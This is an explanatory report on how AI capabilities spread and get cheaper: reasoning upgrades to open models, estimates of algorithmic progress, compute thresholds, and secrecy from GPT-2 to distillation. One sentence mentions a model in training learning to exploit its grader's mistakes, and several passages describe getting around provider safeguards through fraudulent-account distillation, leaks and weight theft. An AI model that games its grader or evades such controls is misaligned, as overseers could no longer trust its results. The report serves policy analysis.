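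A search tool can fill some of these gaps. Davidson and colleagues describe WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could browse the web and choose the best of several answers. On a test of truthfulness, these additions improved a small model more than training it with 220 times the compute would have. But a search finds only what somebody has published, and the user or the model has to recognise the useful parts.

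R1's training method also needs answers that a program can check quickly. Guo and colleagues made little use of it for software engineering because the tests took too long, and R1 scored only 49.2% on a set of real programming tasks, compared with V3's 42.0%. If another model grades the answers instead, the model in training may learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. The method is therefore probably more useful for hacking than for biological weapons, because a program can immediately check whether an attack on a practice computer has worked, while testing a laboratory procedure requires doing the experiment.

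Running an enhanced model can be expensive, but mainly for people who want many answers. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, a method that multiplies the cost by 200 raises it to $2. A fraudster who wants a million messages would have to pay $2 million instead of $10,000, but somebody who wants one good answer to a dangerous question would hardly notice the increase. Long reasoning also takes time. V3 can produce almost 20 tokens a second on a $10,000 server, and R1 is the same size. At that speed, R1 would take about five minutes to produce an answer of 6,100 tokens, roughly the average length of its training examples in mathematics.

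A method that improves a 2024 model will often improve a 2026 model too, and larger models tend to benefit more, so somebody looking for the most dangerous open-weight model would usually start with a recent one. An upgraded old model matters most when newer models have a protection that it lacks. For example, if developers begin to filter dangerous biology out of their training data, somebody could undermine their efforts by applying a better reasoning method to an older, unfiltered model.

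Longer reasoning, the upgrade that R1 made famous, is now largely built into models. GPT-5 and the smaller gpt-oss model, two of the 14 models tested, have settings for low, medium and high reasoning effort. A developer that tests such a model at the highest setting has already allowed for much of what longer reasoning can add. But its results will go out of date when somebody publishes a method the developer did not know about.

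### What a developer can still do

Nobody can withdraw these methods. Muennighoff and colleagues published their data, code and weights, and DeepSeek published R1 and the method used to train it. Anyone who has read about adding the word "Wait" only needs to download a model to use the trick.

Developers cannot neutralise these published methods with a patch, just as they cannot patch away an efficient architecture. For a hosted model, Davidson and colleagues suggest that the provider monitor customers' use and block risky enhancements by limiting features or the number of requests. The provider can also apply a new method itself, retest the model and strengthen the safeguards if needed. The developer of an open-weight model can only repeat the tests.

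For a time, providers also had some control over the supply of training examples. Alpaca and s1 both depended on answers from a hosted model, so OpenAI or Google could have refused further requests if they had noticed what the researchers were doing. Refusing would not have affected the examples already published, and after January 2025 it would not have stopped people from making new ones, because anyone with enough hardware could run R1 and collect its reasoning without a provider's permission.

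Tracing is harder still, because 26 minutes of fine-tuning on rented chips looks much like any other small job. Websites can count dataset downloads, but people who upgrade a model privately need not tell anyone. The most useful response is probably to retest widely used open-weight models whenever an important method appears. Developers cannot withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous, but defenders will know what to prepare for.

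## How fast a given capability becomes cheap, and who gains first

DeepSeek's design and R1's training method are two of many published ideas that make it cheaper to build a model as good as last year's best. As the cost falls, a group that can't afford to train a dangerous model today may be able to later, even if nobody leaks an existing one or breaks its safeguards. The largest developers can use the same ideas and usually benefit from them sooner.

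### Access and performance

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, split the cost of a model into two steps. A developer's money buys a certain number of operations, and the training method turns those operations into performance. If the developer spends *i* dollars, then

performance = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)),

where *f*ₕ depends on the price of chips and *f*ₐ on the quality of the algorithms. Both improve with time.

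In 2017, training an image-recognition model to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000. By 2021 it cost $5, or 200 times less. Chips were doubling in operations per dollar about every two years, and better algorithms were halving the compute needed about every nine months. Over four years, that is a 4-fold gain from chips and a 40-fold gain from algorithms, which multiply to 160, close to the actual fall.

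Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of such progress. More people can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and everyone can get more performance from their existing budget (the performance effect).

Suppose that a new ability requires 1,000 units of compute with today's methods, and that three developers can afford 500, 50 and 5 units. If methods improve threefold each year, the richest developer will have the ability within one year, the next within three and the poorest within five. By then the richest can do what would once have taken 121,500 units, so it is still a hundred times ahead of the poorest. In general, a developer with 1/*r* of the leader's budget gets there later by

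ln *r* / ln *g* years,

where *g* is the yearly gain. Faster progress shortens the wait but leaves the leader's advantage in compute unchanged.

This is why large developers tend to encounter dangerous capabilities first. Their lead is larger in practice than in the example because they also increase their spending. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Large developers also keep some of their best methods secret.

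However, a small laboratory could train a dangerous specialised biological model before any large company had seen the danger, because such models can take little compute. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of GPT-3's total. Leaders also lose their advantage once a task has little room for improvement. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a richer developer can hardly do better.

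The access effect also has benefits. Pilz and colleagues expect individuals and small research groups to try a wider range of uses than companies do, because their interests are more varied.

### Three times a year, or sixty

The best-known estimate of progress in training language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), whose lead author was Anson Ho of Epoch AI. The researchers started from a formula for a model's error in predicting text,

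error = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β,

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of training text, *E* is the error that no model can avoid, and the other letters are constants. They then let the effective values of *N* and *D* grow exponentially with the year, as *Algorithmic progress in language models* explains, so that a parameter in a 2023 model counts for more than one in a 2013 model.

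An estimate based on 231 models from 2012 to 2023 is that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, a nearly 3-fold efficiency gain per year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 4.5 to 14.3 months, or a 1.8- to 6.3-fold gain per year. The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text.

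Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores instead of prediction errors. Any single test soon becomes too easy, so they combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into one scale. They assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F* as

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*,

where *k* measures how much extra compute helps and *b* measures the quality of the methods. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of

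e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

The estimate of *k* is based on only twelve models and varies widely depending on which are used. The Llama 2 family alone gives a gain of 4 times a year, and the Llama 3.1 family alone gives 20 times. Ho and colleagues put the full range at 1 to 50.

The highest of the three estimates comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post by Aaron Scher for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Scher took a series of scores on an index of ten tests. For each score, he found the first model to reach it, and then every later model that reached it with less compute than any before. The slope of a line through these records gives the yearly reduction in the compute needed. The median reduction was 16 times a year. An average weighted towards the scores he trusted most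 was 57, which he rounded to 60.

The individual slopes ranged from 2 to about 30,000 times a year, so the method is very noisy. Ho and colleagues had tried a similar method in an appendix, got a median of about 10, and called it quite unreliable. In the full text of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher's best guess is 20 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate lies between 2 and 200.

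One comparison he gives is easier to judge. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B did better than its Qwen2.5-72B, came out seven and a half months later and used about a tenth of the training compute. That is a rate of

10^(12/7.5) ≈ 40 times a year.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Scher measured how quickly developers catch up with an ability that somebody else already has. These developers can train on the leader's answers, as the makers of s1 did, and their compute total excludes what the leader used. DistilBERT, an early example of this technique, kept 97% of the original model's abilities and took 3% of the compute. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude such models from their main estimate to isolate the effect of better methods. Scher included them, which makes sense for predicting who will get a dangerous ability, since developers will use whatever help they can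 find.

His figure is probably still too high. Newer models reason for longer before answering, which raises their scores without adding to the training compute he counted. Their developers are also more likely to have trained them for these particular tests. Because only the record lows count, underestimating one model's compute can distort a whole line.

A critic on the forum where Scher posted his work blamed the result on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. When Scher left them out, the weighted average fell to 44× a year, while the median stayed at 16×. The critic accepted that this objection was wrong but still thought the method overestimated progress. He also agreed that 3× a year was too low an estimate of catch-up progress.

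*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives more reason to doubt the highest figures. It uses about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the upper limit on the score developers could reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. On four of six tests, limits estimated from older models predicted those of newer models well. In mathematics, the limit kept rising. If the compute needed for a given score had fallen 16-fold every year, the limits would probably have risen on most tests, except where scores were already close to the maximum.

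Ho reviewed all these estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and criticized his own 2024 paper for assuming that every developer's methods were equally good at any one time. Correcting this might make the growth rate as much as nine times slower. His best guess for all training, including the phases after pre-training, is about 10 times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, though he says this guess might change from day to day.

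### From $100 million to $1 million

If the gain from better methods stays at *g* times a year, the cost of a $100 million training run falls to $1 million in ln 100 / ln *g* years. Chips also get cheaper. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that compute per dollar has grown about 1.5 times a year for six decades. The last column of the table includes both gains.

| Yearly gain from better methods | Cost after two years | Years until the run costs $1 million | Years if chips also improve 1.5 times a year |
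|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | $11 million | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| 6 times | $2.8 million | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 16 times | $390,000 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 60 times | $28,000 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

The highest rate surely can't last. At 60 times a year, the same model would cost less than $8 after four years.

Like the $5.6 million for DeepSeek-V3, the sum covers only the final training run, and the developer's other costs may not fall at the same rate. A criminal group would also have to find engineers able to do the training.

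It also assumes that everyone gets each improvement at once. A group without the leaders' unpublished methods will take longer, as will one that can't collect answers from a stronger model, because some of the fastest catching up depends on those answers. But someone who wants a single dangerous ability may not need to match the original model at everything, and could perhaps train a narrower model for less money.

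### Gains that depend on scale

The table also assumes that a better method saves everyone the same proportion of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. According to the 2024 estimate, developers could train a language model 22,000 times more efficiently in 2023 than in 2012. Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify which inventions had produced this gain.

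Researchers took a small transformer, changed one part at a time, such as the optimizer or the way the model records the order of words, and measured how much compute it needed to reach the same error. Most improvements cut compute by less than a factor of two. They also compared transformers with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. Together, all the improvements they tested, including the change from LSTMs to transformers, cut compute by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7, so some of them overlap.

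The team did not test mixture-of-experts designs, better training data or better ways of splitting text into tokens. Adding other researchers' estimates for these raised the total to about 76, which still left a factor of 290 unexplained.

The explanation they propose is that some inventions help more as models get bigger. They trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and found that the transformer saved a factor of 7.9 at one level of error and 29 at a lower, more demanding one. Extending the trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023, gave a saving of 352. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more text added a factor of 3.7, and the remaining improvements a factor of 2.6. Together that makes

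352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400,

which is much closer to 22,000. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total might be only 20, less than the 32-fold improvement in chips that they expect over ten years. They conclude that large developers have gained far more from new algorithms than small ones.

The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. Epoch AI points out that the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and below 10¹⁷ for the LSTMs, so the estimates for large models extend the trend about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. The 2024 paper had looked for such changes in its own data and judged them negligible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress has favoured large models but suggests another reason. Developers expected more compute every year, so they looked for methods that would work well with it. If compute became scarce, they might look harder for methods that suit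 small budgets.

Who counts as small also matters. 10¹⁶ operations are far too few to build a dangerous language model, since a single advanced chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would finish them in ten seconds. At the prices DeepSeek reported for V3, $1 million pays for about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, more than Gundlach and colleagues' figure for a notable model in 2023. A group with that much money would already benefit from nearly all the gains they measured. The fact that past gains depended on scale therefore offers little protection against a well-funded criminal group or a small state, though it may explain why hobbyists and university laboratories have fallen behind.

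If the next important invention helps only above 10²⁶ FLOP, the leaders will become more capable and a developer with $1 million will get nothing from it for some time. The yearly gain might also shrink if developers stopped increasing their compute, since much of the measured progress may have come from using a few old ideas at larger scale. Chip restrictions would then slow the spread of capabilities both by limiting compute and by making some new methods less useful.

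### Cheap to train and cheap to run

A developer pays to train a model once, but each answer costs money to produce, and that price has also fallen quickly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the price of a fixed level of ability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the test and the level. Those figures reflect cheaper chips and changes in pricing as well as better methods. For open-weight models on the GPQA Diamond science test, better algorithms alone cut the price by a factor of about 3.2 per year.

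That is close to the 2024 estimate for training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum essay, also quotes a guess of about a factor of 4 a year from Anthropic's Dario Amodei. The cost of running a model can fall while the cost of training one rises, so the agreement means less than it appears to.

A developer can make a small model's answers cheaper by training it on far more text than would make sense if training were the only expense. Using 10 to 100 times more compute for training cuts the cost of running the model by roughly a factor of 10. Conversely, Qwen3-30B-A3B took a tenth as much compute to train as the larger model it beat, but costs more to use because it writes many more tokens before it answers.

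Prices per token can mislead for the same reason. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) finds that the price of an input token fell about 60-fold between GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-5.6 Luna in 2026. That is only about twofold a year, but the two models differ greatly in ability. The paper also reports that the cheapest current models match the best models of three months earlier on most tests of professional and agentic work.

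As with enhanced models, the cost of running a model mainly hinders people who need a great many answers. Scher cites research in which a language model produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each. Training is the main obstacle, and anyone who can download a suitable model avoids it. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by about four to seven months, much less than any of the times in the table. The table therefore shows how long an ability stays out of reach if nobody publishes or leaks the weights.

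### What happens to a fixed threshold

The European Union set a compute threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. Kembery warned that more efficient models begin to fall below such thresholds. Meanwhile, the largest developers are using more compute. *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth at about 5 times a year for the most compute-intensive models, and the largest runs have now probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. A fixed threshold therefore covers more of the leading models each year while missing more of the models that match earlier leaders with less compute.

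*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that regulators must lower the compute threshold if developers can train a catastrophically dangerous model below it. Training a model with less compute doesn't make it any safer if it can help someone make a biological weapon. DeepSeek-V3 had already shown how much a developer could achieve with a third of the European compute limit.

It is hard to decide how far to lower the threshold. If efficiency improves threefold each year, a regulator would have to lower it from 10²⁵ to about 3.7 × 10²³ to cover the same capability after three years. That much compute costs around $600,000 at V3's prices. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, the threshold would have to be 4.6 × 10²², or about $80,000 of compute. At sixtyfold, it would be below what AlphaFold used, and that compute would cost less than $100. Because nobody knows which rate is right, legislators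 can't write a sensible schedule into law.

A much lower threshold would also cover universities and small companies whose models add nothing to what people can already download. The regulator would have to read all their reports, and developers with bad intentions could choose not to file one. *The Closing Window* also predicts that small training runs will move to unmonitored clusters. The paper concludes that governing AI through compute would probably be infeasible if one ordinary graphics card were enough for such a run.

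Whether to lower a threshold therefore depends on its purpose. A regulator trying to find new dangers early should focus on the largest training runs, where most of them are likely to appear. A fixed threshold does this well enough, though it may need to rise if it begins to cover too many ordinary models. A lower threshold would help keep a known dangerous capability from spreading, but only while training a model with that capability still requires a large cluster. After that, regulators would do better to test widely available models for the capability, regardless of training compute, and to control the other things an attacker needs.

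### Whether the head start protects the public

The critical period, as Pilz and colleagues call it, is the time between the first discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread to malicious people. In the table, this period lasts between 1.1 and 4.2 years if the leader's budget is a hundred times an attacker's, but it ends immediately if the leader publishes the weights.

Defenders can't use all of that time. The developer may not notice the ability until customers have used the model for months, and then has to tell people who can do something about it. If noticing takes six months and the whole period lasts 1.1 years, defenders have about seven months left. Pilz and colleagues therefore want governments to require thorough testing of the largest models and to set up ways for developers to share what they find.

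This head start, like the lag of open-weight models, is most useful in cybersecurity, where defenders can repair flaws before weaker models find them. The company with the strongest model can also run more copies of it than an attacker can afford. However, defenders may need permission to work on sensitive networks.

A stronger model helps defenders less when one successful attack can do enormous damage. For example, Pilz and colleagues write that even a very capable model for predicting how proteins behave may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a weaker model. A cure would also have to be tested, manufactured and distributed, which takes time however good the model is.

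The access effect makes this worse by adding potential attackers. Suppose five groups can train a dangerous model this year, 500 can in four years, and the same small share would use it to attack. To keep the expected number of successful attacks the same, defenders would have to make each attempt a hundred times less likely to succeed. In cybersecurity, better tools might offset part of the increase in attackers, and most victims can recover. But a single successful attack with an engineered disease could do unacceptable harm.

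Some defences work whatever model an attacker has. Governments can control laboratory equipment and require DNA synthesis companies to check what their customers order. These measures take years to introduce and need cooperation from many countries, so the head start is useful here mainly as a warning that governments should begin.

Developers might also agree to stop training more capable models once they discover an ability they can't defend against. Pilz and colleagues think such a pause would probably work only while few organisations have the ability. If the pause lasts, cheaper training will gradually let others develop the same ability, and the developers who stopped will have less of an advantage to use for defence. For abilities that strongly favour the attacker, the researchers want governments to prepare restrictions in advance, possibly including a halt to particular kinds of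 research.

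## Withholding AI research: from GPT-2 to unpublished model designs

Developers can carry out dangerous research and withhold some of the results, rather than halt it. They have withheld finished models, model designs and training methods. The delay this creates depends on how soon others can get the same results another way.

### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write a page or more of fairly coherent text. It published a paper and a version of the model one twelfth the size, but held back the full weights, the training code and the training text. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that OpenAI did this because people might use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others or mass-produce spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.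 It knew some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped few would at first and that the field would have time to discuss the problem.

OpenAI began calling this a "staged release" only in May, according to MIT Technology Review.

| Date (2019) | Parameters in the released model |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion |

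By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but nobody had published a full-size model. Later that month, two master's students at Brown University who had never worked on language models published one. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington, and collected training text from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. Google provided the computing, which would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* that their results were similar to OpenAI's on most tests, and argued that anyone interested could replicate GPT-2.

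Withholding the weights kept a full-size GPT-2 from the public for about six months. The delay might have been shorter if other researchers had not cooperated. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had planned to publish his own replication but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. The Grover team and the company Hugging Face also held back larger models for a time.

### What OpenAI learned from the delay

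Releasing GPT-2 in stages let OpenAI measure what each larger model added. In a Cornell University survey, people rated the credibility of text from the 355-million-parameter model at 6.07 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next larger model and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI counted the small size of the last increase as a reason to release the full model.

OpenAI also watched public forums for signs of misuse. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, found people discussing misuse, but no malicious code or large-scale misuse. They attributed the discussion to press coverage of the announcement, and it had declined by mid-May. Publicly calling a model too dangerous to release may therefore have attracted some of the people OpenAI was worried about, though those people seemed to have little technical skill. OpenAI could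 not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing in private.

OpenAI also had trouble finding out how long its secret would last. Before the announcement, it did not know whether other laboratories were about to publish something similar, and afterwards it could learn little about how far replications had progressed. Solaiman and colleagues recommended better communication between laboratories, because the effect of one developer's decision often depends on what the others do.

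People still disagree about whether OpenAI's caution with GPT-2 was justified. In 2025 the company called it "outsized caution" that came from expecting powerful AI to arrive in a sudden jump. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later headed OpenAI's policy research, replied that none of the caution had rested on that expectation. He feared that the company was setting up a burden of proof under which it would keep releasing models unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*).

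Brundage has the stronger argument. GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, but OpenAI could not have been sure of that in February 2019, and waiting delayed researchers by nine months at most. Jack Clark, who helped write the original announcement, was more self-critical. In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) recalled "wild-eyed technologists" making very confident claims. In a passage quoted in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024), he also compared predicting AI risks to financial trading, where somebody can be right about what will happen and still get the timing wrong.

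Kembery opens his conclusion with a remark by Clark, who came to doubt that anyone can control a technology that becomes "more than a hundred times cheaper to do in half a decade". According to a post quoted by Willison (2026), the developer of nanochat, an open-source training program, puts the cost of originally training GPT-2 at about $43,000 and can now beat the model's test score for about $73. This means the cost fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year, a rate at which it would still have been about $17,000 after one year. Falling costs didn't defeat OpenAI's secrecy in 2019, because a university group with donated computing time could already afford to train the model.

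### GPT-4's undisclosed design

With GPT-2, OpenAI had withheld the weights but described the design. In March 2023 it released GPT-4 as a hosted model and withheld both the weights and the design. GPT-4's technical report covered test results and risks but gave no details of the architecture, size, hardware, training compute, training data or training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason at the time, though he expected safety to become more important.

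His answer fits the circumstances. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, so hardly anyone except a rival company or a state could have used its design. Kembery writes that giving away such a model's weights, architecture and training data would be "financial suicide", or at least a great help to competitors. OpenAI was also selling access to GPT-4, whereas in 2019 it had given the full GPT-2 to research partners who were studying its dangers. A company that slows its rivals to protect its profits may still slow the spread of a dangerous ability. But it will tend to keep valuable methods secret even if they are harmless, and may publish a dangerous method that has little commercial value.

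The table compares how long three things that OpenAI withheld stayed scarce. The third is the method behind o1, its first reasoning model.

| Withheld | Announced | First close public equivalent | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's full weights | February 2019 | OpenGPT-2, August 2019 | 6 months |
| GPT-4's design | March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 16 months |
| o1's training method | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months |

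An equivalent here is something public that gives roughly the same ability. Llama 3.1 405B performed about as well as GPT-4 in Meta's own tests, but the two designs may be quite different, and outsiders can't tell how closely R1's training resembles o1's. Secrecy also caused less than the full 16 months of delay, because a rival with a complete description of GPT-4 would still have needed thousands of chips and many months.

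The short delay for o1 suggests that an announcement can give away much of a secret. OpenAI said it had used trial-and-error training to improve the model's reasoning, and the model's test scores showed that this worked. Other developers then knew which line of research was worth funding. A company that wants to keep a method from spreading would have to hide the results too, which is difficult if it wants to sell the model.

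### Ways around secrecy

A method can reach a rival when someone who knows it changes jobs. Of the seven people named on the original GPT-2 announcement, three (Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Clark) later helped found Anthropic. Under California law, companies generally can't stop employees from joining a competitor. Former employees aren't allowed to take files or disclose trade secrets, but they still remember which experiments failed, and that knowledge alone can save a new employer a lot of computing.

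Thieves may also take the weights or the methods. Kembery cites a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND that described about 38 ways to steal a model's weights from a company. It concluded that companies could not yet protect their weights against the most capable states. He thinks capability keys may be much easier to steal, especially if nobody has recognised them as sensitive. A company can watch for someone copying a file of several hundred gigabytes, but a useful training trick may be in an ordinary email.

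A leak can end a planned delay early. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model and planned to release the weights later, but *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked after 12 days.

Sharing a model with trusted partners makes leaks more likely, as Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged. If each partner independently had a 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be

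1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 0.08

with the four partners that OpenAI had for GPT-2, and about 0.64 with fifty.

Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, lets a developer copy some of a stronger model's abilities without learning how that model works. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text written by GPT-3.5, and Kembery reports that they matched or beat some models with about twice as many parameters.

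In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this to Claude. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with the model. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. For comparison, DeepSeek had used about 800,000 examples to train the smaller versions of R1.

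These are Anthropic's own figures, and outsiders can't check how it linked the accounts to the three developers. The company competes with them and has campaigned for tighter restrictions on selling chips to China, so it had an interest in making the accusation. The count also doesn't show how much the exchanges improved anyone's model. But s1 had already reported large gains from 1,000 examples, so even the smallest of the three sets of exchanges could have been useful.

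Providers can make distillation harder by closing suspicious accounts or by hiding some of a model's output. OpenAI, for example, showed o1's users only a summary of the model's reasoning, which is less useful for training than the full text. But providers cannot prevent distillation entirely while they sell answers, because an answer that helps a customer can usually help train a model too.

### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

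Several researchers defended publishing models like GPT-2 by comparing it to disclosing software flaws. They argued that attackers would find out anyway and that defenders needed the knowledge to prepare. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, accept that this often holds for software but deny that it can be assumed for AI.

They start with what attackers gain. Publication makes no difference to an attacker who would have discovered the same thing independently, or to one who lacks the skill or money to use it. It helps most in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", where somebody can apply a discovery but could not have made it. If *a* is the chance that a group could use a discovery once it is public, and *d* is the chance that it would have made and used the discovery anyway, then publication raises the group's chance of having the ability by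 *a* − *d*. Some invented figures show the effect:

| Group | *a* | *d* | Gain from publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Well-funded criminal group | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Leading state laboratory | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Who benefits from a publication depends on what the researcher releases. An original idea mainly helps skilled groups that were close to finding it themselves. Code helps less skilled people who could not have written it from the paper, and weights help those who can't pay for training. A researcher can therefore publish an idea and withhold the code, although someone else may soon write it.

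Defenders also gain if they did not already know about the danger and can do something about it. A software company can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many users install it automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a weakness in master-key systems that a researcher published in 2003. He showed how someone with the key to a single door could work out the master key for the whole building. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks in one building after another. With nuclear weapons, knowing how to design a centrifuge for enriching uranium does not help anyone build a better bunker.

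They think AI misuse is often more like the case of locks than that of software, because AI can exploit ordinary habits of trust by imitating people. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to impersonate a company's chief executive on the telephone. Recognising people by their voices is a useful habit that no patch can remove.

OpenAI's experience with GPT-2 shows how hard it is to defend against AI-written text by detecting it. Its detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output. Suppose 1% of a million posts are AI-written and the detector classifies both AI-written and genuine posts correctly 95% of the time. It would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 AI-written posts but also flag 49,500 genuine ones, so 84% of the flagged posts would be genuine. Attackers can also test their text against a published detector and use only what gets through.

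Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will harm security more than it helps in a significant fraction of AI cases. Their argument is strongest for fraud and propaganda, and weaker for cyberattacks, where an AI system may exploit an ordinary software flaw that somebody can patch. The paper predates the models that raise the most serious biological concerns, but its remarks about viruses that are hard to vaccinate against apply directly to those models.

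Researchers often say that their paper adds no risk because another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe want them to disregard this and ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. That is a good way to choose a common rule, since otherwise every group can excuse itself by pointing to the others. But it exaggerates what one group achieves by keeping quiet when the others don't intend to do the same. OpenAI gained six months with GPT-2 partly because several other groups also held back.

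### The case against secrecy

If only a few companies know how to build the strongest models, they gain power over everyone who needs one. Solaiman and colleagues worried that private sharing could harm researchers with little computing power. Shevlane and Dafoe measure only how publishing affects security, and they say its other benefits may outweigh a loss of security. Such benefits include the savings and competition that followed DeepSeek-V3.

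Secrecy also makes it harder to check developers' claims. Some critics suspected in 2019 that OpenAI was exaggerating GPT-2's dangers for publicity, and few of them could test the full model. Shevlane and Dafoe note that open research lets outsiders see what laboratories are working on and hold them to account. Such scrutiny matters more for a model like GPT-4, whose developer has products to sell. Giving selected auditors early access partly helps, but *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) points out that auditors may fear losing that access if they publish something unflattering.

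Secrecy can also delay defence. Gokaslan and colleagues released their model partly because they considered large language models the best tool available against machine-written text. OpenAI had partly met this need in May 2019 by publishing about 250,000 samples from each size of GPT-2 under each setting it used. Researchers could train a detector on these without having the full model. Publishing samples is a good compromise when defenders need examples of an attack more than the means of producing it, but it doesn't work when they need to use the model themselves, for instance to search their own software for flaws.

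Together, these objections are a good reason not to make secrecy the normal practice. They are much weaker against withholding one clearly dangerous result and explaining it in confidence to people who can prepare.

### What the law can stop

American export rules do little to stop publication. The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department enforces, generally do not apply to information that is already published, meaning the public can get it and share it freely. They also exempt most basic research that scientists intend to publish.

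In January 2025 the Biden administration restricted exports of the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but exempted weights that the developer had published. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, just before most of its requirements took effect. The general exemption for published information is much older and did not depend on that rule. The Fable 5 directive of June 2026 applied to models that Anthropic kept on its own servers, so it did not test the exemption.

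A company may therefore need a licence to send a controlled technology privately to a foreign partner, but generally doesn't need one to publish the same information. This means export law can support a developer's decision to keep something secret, but is a poor tool for preventing publication.

A government that wanted to forbid publication would need other powers, and in the United States a ban would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Kembery notes that legal scholars in America and Europe still dispute how far free speech covers scientific information. He also cites the argument that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone a right to share in scientific progress, but replies that nobody takes this literally, since companies already patent inventions and bind their staff to confidentiality. But those are secrets people choose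 to keep, and a state that silences an unwilling researcher needs a stronger justification.

### What a workable policy must specify

For now, developers themselves make most decisions about withholding research. In 2022 Conjecture, an AI company Leahy had co-founded, published a policy on information hazards, which are facts that could help somebody cause harm. The policy set out several levels of secrecy and how they relate. Kembery knew of no other company that had published such a policy by 2024, so Conjecture deserves some credit for opening its rules to criticism.

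His main criticism is that the policy did not connect the levels to actual technologies. It gave no analysis of why a piece of information belonged at one level rather than another, and left the choice to an appointed coordinator. He doubts that this would work in a larger company, and objects that the policy did not hold coordinators accountable for their mistakes.

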